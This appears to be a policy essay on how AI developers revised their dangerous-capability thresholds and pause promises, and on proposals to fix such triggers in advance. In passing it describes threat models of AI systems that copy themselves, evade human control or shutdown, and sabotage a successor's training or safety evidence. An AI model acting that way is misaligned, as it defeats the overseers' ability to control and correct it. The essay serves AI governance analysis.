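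Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public was stricter than anything OpenAI's top threshold led to five months later. Mythos Preview had taken over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which later took over a hardened network in every completed run, was released to ordinary ChatGPT users with safeguards. Anthropic evidently did not need a written threshold to be cautious, and OpenAI's threshold did not guarantee the most cautious response. But because Anthropic had made no promise about hacking, it could lift its restriction at any time without explaining what had changed.

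Comparable models soon reached the public. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, had matched Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. By summer, Anthropic itself was offering Claude Fable 5.

Better safeguards explain at least part of this. Anthropic put more filters on Fable 5 than on its twin, Mythos 5, so it did not simply decide that the ability was harmless. OpenAI's refusal rates also improved greatly between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Both companies now sell a powerful model to everyone and keep its most dangerous uses for a smaller group. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that Washington stopped access to Fable and Mythos in June, and that the model returned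 in July with the government involved. If that is right, officials also influenced when the public got it.

Expectations also changed once GPT-5.5 was on sale, because withholding a model of similar ability then protected fewer people, and freely downloadable models would predictably follow. The AI Security Institute had found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking. With that lag, they would match the April version of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. The institute has since measured a smaller gap, but it warns that this does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability. A temporary restriction makes sense here because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

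This reasoning is hard to separate from familiarity, because a few months of seeing such models in use could have made both companies more comfortable with releasing them. But people who had grown used to the danger would hardly have rated Astra Critical on mixed evidence, or spent so much computing power on monitoring it. Competition and better safeguards explain more than familiarity does. It does seem to have become normal for the public to use a model with dangerous hacking abilities, as long as filters restrict access to those abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their own resilience after the Zero Energy results. In April, the main precaution had been to keep the model away from the public.

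## Categories and pause promises removed from the frameworks

A company can go further than rewording a threshold. It can drop a danger from its framework, which leaves no threshold for a model to cross, or withdraw what it promised to do about the danger. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and over the preceding six months all three companies dropped their thresholds for models that can copy themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

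### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model reached the High level for persuasion if it could influence people about as strongly as the rare individuals who change national opinion. OpenAI thought such a model could bias elections. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

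OpenAI's models were one level below High for persuasion when the company removed that category. In 2024, OpenAI tested how articles and chatbots made with GPT-4o affected people's political opinions. Overall, they were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model Medium. It gave newer models the same rating in early 2025.

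Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It now deals with persuasion through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of propaganda operations. These policies can catch some misuse, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded a nonprofit to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that downgrading persuasion was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

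Better knowledge of the danger is a weak explanation for the change. OpenAI did not point to evidence that persuasive models were safer than it had thought. Two weeks earlier, the San Diego researchers had reported that people picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation. A company can block questions about viruses and still sell a useful chatbot, but many customers want persuasive writing, so a High rating would have been very awkward. OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, also had no persuasion category. Its October 2024 policy left persuasion out because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood", and Anthropic repeated this in May 2025.

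Familiarity is a more plausible explanation here than for most thresholds. By 2025 people used chatbots every day to write adverts and speeches, and chatbots had not obviously decided any election. OpenAI's new criteria also prioritise sudden harms over gradual ones, and people get used to gradual harms most easily. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a company that had never grown used to persuasive chatbots might have chosen the same criteria.

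Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, based on its own research into how AI manipulates people. The threshold covers a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause additional harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind's staff were just as used to chatbots as OpenAI's, so familiarity does not make a company abandon the subject. The addition also counts against the idea that persuasion is too hard to measure, though "severe scale" leaves Google DeepMind a lot of room to decide that a model does not meet the threshold.

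### Models that copy themselves

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money and computers, and keep running without human help. In 2023 Anthropic defined two ways for a model to reach ASL-3, one of which was showing early signs of this ability. A model crossed this threshold if it succeeded on half of a list of tasks, even if it first needed extra training that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Anthropic chose the tasks with help from ARC Evals, which became METR.

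Anthropic set this threshold low on purpose, expecting that a model that passed would still be unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. A model similar to Claude 2 had already fallen clearly short. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus also fell short, failing at least three of five tasks.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, a level of ability that calls for more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting its ASL-3 security standard by then, and promised a public update on its progress. The new policy mentioned replication only in passing, as an ability that might deserve similar attention.

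Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threat. It had since concluded that a model with the abilities it first described would not need ASL-3 safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for a higher threshold, and Anthropic had sketched one in 2023, for a model that could clearly replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. But the 2024 policy removed the original threshold and did not set a higher one.

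Anthropic admits in its online archive of policy changes that it replaced the original tasks in its latest evaluations before amending the policy, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been. But anyone who relied on the published policy would have been wrong about what the company was measuring.

Better knowledge is the best explanation for the demotion, although Anthropic cited no study. Anthropic had already conceded in its 2023 policy that models at this level were not very dangerous, and nobody could have grown used to an ability that models did not yet have. The timing raises slight doubt, because a week later Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

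The other two companies soon made similar changes. Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. In February 2025 the company dropped that threshold and added levels for a model's ability to evade human control. OpenAI's 2023 framework had treated a model that could survive and replicate in the wild as Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of subjects it studies without setting thresholds. The three companies may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, but it is also easier for a company to drop a threshold after another has done so.

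### What counts as a catastrophe

Anthropic removed more categories in February 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation, but GovAI suggests the company may now think these dangers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A change in definition supports this guess. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.0, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. A reader who compared only the thresholds would miss this loosening.

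Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy at a bad time. The old policy had committed the company to test for hacking ability and document important results. Less than two months after removing that commitment, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The company evidently still took hacking seriously, so familiarity is a poor explanation for the removal. More likely, Anthropic was narrowing its policy to the largest dangers and planned to handle the rest elsewhere.

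Version 3.0 also added a category for AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have such extensive access, that they could commit sabotage with disastrous later consequences. For example, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about whether that successor is safe. This category covers some of the same risks as the old replication threshold, but it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do.

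### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety measures. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

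Under the policy, if a model in training failed a danger test before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the danger level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them.

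To avoid training past the point where danger was supposed to begin, the company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to set its alarms a sixfold increase before that point. A model that fell just short of triggering an alarm in one test would therefore be tested again before it reached the supposed danger point.

By May 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the promise. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic called the harshest steps unlikely.

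The promise also had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. GovAI concludes that the commitments had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause promise was binding and did not correct that impression.

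A promise can also weaken when a company relaxes a rule it has failed to follow, as Anthropic did twice after reviewing its first year of compliance. The review found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one field had not been designed for the sixfold margin. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold requirement. It had respectable reasons, including that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet estimate the margin reliably.

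### How version 3.0 replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has two lists of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. The table gives three examples from the policy.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
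| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
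| Dramatically faster AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep and search records of AI development, and test alignment | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor company insiders, including the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the first two dangers but does not guarantee it. Its recommendations and promises differ most for the most capable models. The recommendation for these models probably calls for security that could stop a state from stealing them, but Anthropic promises only projects that might one day provide that security.

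Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

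These conditions reverse the effect of unclear evidence. Under the old policy, Anthropic had the burden of proof, so uncertainty led to more caution. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can continue when it is uncertain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

The commitments became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. OpenAI was already selling its Astra models by then, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close. In its current policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The six-week delay it announced at the end of November shows that this commitment can affect what the company does.

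### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic says it had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question either.

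Some safeguards for more capable models also looked unachievable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers would probably require government help. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, according to GovAI. He had also worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, and his defence of the change is more enthusiastic than Anthropic's official announcement. One of his main arguments is that a promise works best when the goal is difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 standard led staff across the company to build good defences against jailbreaks. The next level seemed so distant that the same pressure produced either attempts that were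 unlikely to succeed or ordinary gradual improvements, and meeting it in time might have required a pause of several years.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company found a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work while its rivals carried on, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but expects it to describe risks more honestly when doing so no longer threatens the company. Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence for this view.

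Karnofsky doubts that one company pausing would persuade anyone while the evidence remained ambiguous. He thinks outsiders might conclude that Anthropic was raising a false alarm, and that competitors would use the time to catch up. He does not rule out a pause in the right political circumstances, but thinks nobody can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

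### The objections

Online critics of the rewrite accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and one argued that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it chooses has not really made one. Several said that employees had described the policy to them as binding and that some people had made career decisions on that basis. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between a dangerous capability and a pause. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental".

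Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding, but replies that amending the policy was far from easy and took about a year. Critics also mentioned a conflict of interest, since Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. The conflict is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, though it does not make them wrong.

The claim about distorted judgement is true, but a company whose staff are under pressure to clear a model can either remove the consequence that creates the pressure or give the decision to someone who is not under pressure. Anthropic mainly removed the consequence. Version 3.0 moves towards outside review, but requires it only when a report covers a model that dramatically speeds up AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still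 make the final decision.

GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, which the researchers consider the best option.

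They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps regulation, but a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. They argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

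GovAI and Karnofsky therefore disagree about how others would interpret a pause. A pause in response to an obvious danger might well persuade governments, but one based on ambiguous test results might not. Anthropic's own account suggests that ambiguous results would come first. This is a fairly strong argument against promising a long pause at the first sign of danger, but a weaker one against promising a short pause, which would be a much smaller sacrifice and could give outsiders time to examine the evidence.

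### Public goals in place of a pause

Anthropic now relies on publicity to do some of what the pause promise was supposed to do. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and reports on its progress. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal in the first roadmap was to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Another was to propose laws that become stricter as the risk grows.

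On April 2, 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These were useful steps, but launching a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for each project, which will be a better test.

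Anthropic could also weaken the roadmap's goals over time. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. That is close to what it had just done with its higher safeguards, although it also had other reasons. GovAI suggests firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for the work on each goal or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level.

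The other replacement is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened this part of the policy by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic went from requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance receive the complete text to requiring that at least 200 employees do. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

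Outside review has already proved useful. METR found that Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" concealed an estimate of 1.97, which readers could not have learned from a promise to pause. But METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas a threshold that required a pause could have stopped a training run.

Competition is the best explanation for the end of the pause promise, because Anthropic's central argument depends on what its rivals would do. The burden of the higher safeguards also played a large part. Anthropic had learned mostly how hard the safeguards would be to build, and it did not claim that the dangers were smaller than it had thought. Familiarity explains little, since the withdrawn promises concerned abilities that models did not yet have. Karnofsky had begun pressing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards,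 so the change was not a sudden reaction to one model.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's April 2025 clause about rivals says that if another leading developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of danger. It must rigorously confirm the release, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are. The clause was still in the framework in September 2026, but OpenAI did not rely on it to release GPT-6 Astra.

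The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 per cent. If OpenAI relaxed its filters to 61 per cent, a rival following the same rule could not use that change to justify lowering its own. But a third company whose filters stop only 30 per cent would give both a new reason to relax theirs. The least careful developer therefore sets the minimum, although OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk might stop it from going that low.

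Anthropic initially rejected this approach. The table shows how its policy on rivals changed, based on its texts from 2023, 2025 and 2026. GovAI traces the broader escape clause to the October 2024 version.

| Version | How rivals could affect Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Other companies' language models do not count towards the baseline, and only an extreme emergency justifies looser restrictions |
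| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The most demanding safeguards are recommendations, and the risk from rivals' models can help to justify going ahead |

In 2023 Anthropic explained that it excluded other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. By 2026 it was using competition to argue for the opposite policy, citing its rivals' behaviour as a reason not to stop alone.

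An example shows how much risk can build up when companies judge each release only by its marginal risk. Two companies take turns releasing models. Each refuses to release a model that would add more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The chance starts at 1 per cent and every model adds 0.9 points, so every model is allowed. The last column shows the result if both companies instead refused to let the total exceed 3 per cent.

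| Release | Yearly chance if both judge marginal risk | Yearly chance if both obey a fixed limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, by company A | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2, by company B | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3, by company A | 3.7% | 2.8%, release blocked |
| 4, by company B | 4.6% | 2.8%, release blocked |
| 5, by company A | 5.5% | 2.8%, release blocked |
| 6, by company B | 6.4% | 2.8%, release blocked |

After six releases, the chance of a catastrophe is more than six times what it was at the start, although neither company has broken its rule.

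The example also helps to test Anthropic's claim about acting alone. If only company A obeys the fixed limit, it stops after its first release while company B makes all three. The yearly chance is then 4.6 per cent, higher than if both had stopped but lower than 6.4 per cent. Company A's restraint helps because the example assumes that the risks add up. If criminals need only one capable model and company B already sells it, holding back company A's next model may achieve little. Restraint could even do harm if A's customers moved to B and B had weaker safeguards. The risks are more likely to add up when they come from the companies' own use of their models, since each company's systems could go wrong separately.

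Anthropic's policy gives some protection against this kind of creep. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. These rules would make the rising total risk visible, but they set no level at which the company has to stop.

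Competition explains the clauses about rivals almost by definition, and the timing fits. OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, and three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited evidence that the dangers were smaller. But assessing only marginal risk, the risk a new model adds, could allow familiarity to influence decisions later. Once several companies sell a dangerous ability, it becomes part of the baseline, and a company using this measure can treat the ability as ordinary even if its staff still find it alarming.

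## Proposals to fix the trigger in advance

A fixed trigger is a criterion set in advance that a company cannot rewrite or reinterpret when a model comes close to it. Such a trigger would guard against familiarity, competition and commercial pressure, so people can support it without agreeing on which of these does the most damage. The main argument against it is that it would also stop a company from acting on what it learns.

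### Why bind oneself early

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a form. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. Only 10 per cent did when they sat with two people working for the experimenters who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people in this position mostly fear looking foolish and don't really doubt the danger. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky notes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

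Yudkowsky thought that general AI would arrive without any such alarm. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the signs that people once proposed. Machines have achieved them, but few people treated any of them as an alarm because people had never widely agreed on what they would mean. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that people who wait for certainty will not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

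A capability threshold could work as an alarm if people agreed beforehand what crossing it meant and the company announced the crossing where everyone would see it. Anthropic's declaration about AI research in November 2026 didn't meet the second condition because it appeared in an amendment to a prospectus.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a different reason for early commitment in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a sensible planner may abandon a good plan even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government prefers that nobody live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, building dams is better than letting the houses flood, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and move in. The government ends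 up with the result it wanted to avoid, although it made the best available choice at each step.

The same thing can happen to a safety promise. Suppose a company promises to delay any dangerous model until its safeguards work. The product team would lose 2 units by preparing the safeguards early and 10 units if the launch were delayed. Releasing the model without safeguards would cause an expected harm of 6 units, mostly to other people.

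| | The team believes the promise | The team expects an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model is ready | It prepares, since 2 is less than 10 | It does not prepare |
| When the model is ready | The company releases it with safeguards | The company prefers harm of 6 to a delay costing 10, and releases it without them |
| Total cost | 2 | 6 |

The company in this example breaks its promise because the promise was meant to change the team's behaviour earlier, and by launch day it is too late for that. This happens even though nobody has grown used to the danger or learned anything new about it. Kydland and Prescott concluded that rules should be simple, so that everyone notices when they are broken, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after a two-year delay.

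Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, added a political argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who think a dangerous ability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can both accept a promise that applies only if the ability appears, because the first group expects the promise to produce safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. After the ability appears, the second group will face a burden it did not expect, and agreement will be harder.

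### How to write a tripwire

Karnofsky calls the ability that sets off an if-then commitment a tripwire. His 2024 primer starts from an ideal experiment that nobody could run, in which ordinary people try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Researchers then design safer and cheaper approximations, such as laboratory work with a harmless substitute. The cheapest are quizzes so much easier than the real task that a model that fails the quiz would almost certainly fail the task too. The commitment should take effect while the model is still somewhat short of the tripwire, because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

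Because quizzes stop being useful when models pass them, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. For biological weapons, a limit eval might require the model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no better test would be available. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly.

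Under this rule, a company would decide in advance what to do when a test saturates. Anthropic would have had to act on its saturated tests of AI research in early 2026 instead of surveying its own staff.

Karnofsky also sets conditions for choosing a tripwire. There must be a plausible account of how the ability leads to harm, and the safeguards must be hard enough to build that they need preparation. There must also be some real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The invented threshold about stealing $10 million from a bank would probably fail this test. Karnofsky uses fraud as an example of a danger that early incidents might help contain, because banks would respond by improving their defences.

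One of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires is a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion, which researchers could measure in votes changed per dollar. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion four months after the proposal was published. Votes changed per dollar would be difficult to measure, but the proposal shows that a company could at least have written a fairly precise criterion.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies imagine which triggers they would have set in 2020 and obey those now. It gives deceptive behaviour as an example and argues that companies should pause because models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list. This is a good exercise for noticing a shifted baseline, but it is weaker as a rule because someone writing in 2026 already knows which abilities have appeared and can choose triggers that models have met. A real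 commitment from 2020 would also have needed a definition of deception, which people might have disputed just as they dispute present thresholds.

### Ways to make a trigger hard to move

A precise criterion protects against reinterpretation, but a company can still replace it, so the proposals also add rules about who decides and when changes take effect.

| Design | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
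|---|---|---|
| A precise, observable criterion | Stretching vague words | The danger takes a form that the criterion does not describe |
| A decision by an outside body | Pressure on staff to clear a model | The body depends on the company for evidence |
| Changes that apply only to later models | Loosening a rule to launch a particular model | An honest correction comes too late |
| A notice period | Sudden changes that nobody has time to challenge | The company plans ahead and gives notice early |
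| Published reasons | Unexplained changes | A plausible reason is easy to find |
| A legal duty | Walking away from a voluntary promise | The law becomes outdated, or the company still writes the threshold |

A rule that changes apply only to later models would have made the most difference in the cases from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it launched Claude Opus 4, so under this rule it would still have had to protect that model against most insiders. It would also have had to judge models already in training in May 2026 by the February wording of its higher biological threshold, which those models may have met.

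A company could tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after a delay, since wrongly delaying a release usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be too long in a field that changes as fast as AI, but ninety days would still separate most revisions from the launch that prompted them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research the AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations monitor these figures from inside the company. It has not attached consequences to them, but they could become the basis of a trigger assessed by an outside body instead of the company's own managers.

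### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to closely resemble the Californian law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same 30-day rule.

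The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories for a changelog that explains how and why each version of their framework differs from the last. They must give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming a change, but the public may see only a summary. They must also reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

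These rules require companies to give reasons for a change, but not to get permission for it. None of them makes a company wait before relying on a looser threshold, or stops it from applying the change to a model it is about to release. If California's law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could have waited until June 13 to justify its narrower security standard, 22 days after it launched Opus 4. It actually published the change before the launch. Anthropic's policy archive already did much of what the laws now require, but it did not prevent the changes described earlier.

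California does prohibit large developers from breaking their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and from making materially false statements about their compliance. A company that wants to depart from a threshold must therefore change it openly. This prevents discrepancies like the one in 2024, when Anthropic replaced its replication tests before amending its policy.

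Liability can add pressure after harm occurs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing and the power to block models. He also argues that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own, because a court can make a company pay for a bank theft but no company could pay for a pandemic.

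### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They check the results of a large drug trial several times before it ends, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a harmful drug or withholding a very good one. But each extra check makes a false result more likely. If they check five times and stop at the first result that meets the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference.

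They therefore write a stopping rule before the trial starts. One common rule has five checks, and stopping at the first requires a result that chance would produce only about five times in a million. The standard loosens at each check until it is close to the usual one at the last. An independent committee reviews the results and recommends whether to continue. The company and the doctors usually do not see those results during the trial.

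The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this matters for familiar dangers. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Years of routine use had not revealed the danger because doctors expected some of these patients to die anyway.

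AI developers could borrow the practice of fixing the number of tests in advance. Suppose each test has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the company may rely on whichever of three independent tests gives the most reassuring result. The chance of clearing the model is then

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent.

Testing only once, or requiring the model to pass all three, would prevent this. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff had a related fault, because the company followed up only on the answers that pointed towards its threshold.

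Drug trials are an imperfect precedent. A trial counts deaths in two comparable groups, whereas an AI developer must usually infer the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Monitoring committees also treat stopping rules as guidance, and may recommend continuing a trial after a result crosses the threshold, for instance if other evidence contradicts it. But the committee members do not profit from the drug, and they cannot quietly change the standard they apply.

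### Limits on risk and international red lines

A company could fix how much risk it will accept and derive its capability thresholds from that limit. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend something close to this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They think companies should use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but should still base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to use directly.

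The invented bank thief can illustrate the method. Suppose the developer will accept at most two extra thefts a year, and expects 20 people a year to attempt one with its model. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most

2 ÷ 20 = 10 percentage points.

If the number of attempts doubles, the limit falls to 5 points. The developer has decided in advance how new information will move the threshold. A manager who wanted a looser threshold would have to defend a lower estimate of the number of thieves, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim that some level of help is not "significant". But the estimate can still drift, and a range as wide as Anthropic's for biological weapons would let a company justify almost any threshold.

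International red lines are meant to deal with competition, which no company can solve by binding only itself. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for the most powerful countries to sign if-then commitments and check one another's compliance. It builds on a 2024 article in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended such commitments. Sceptics ask how the checking would work, and whether it is wise to race to the threshold and hope to stop there.

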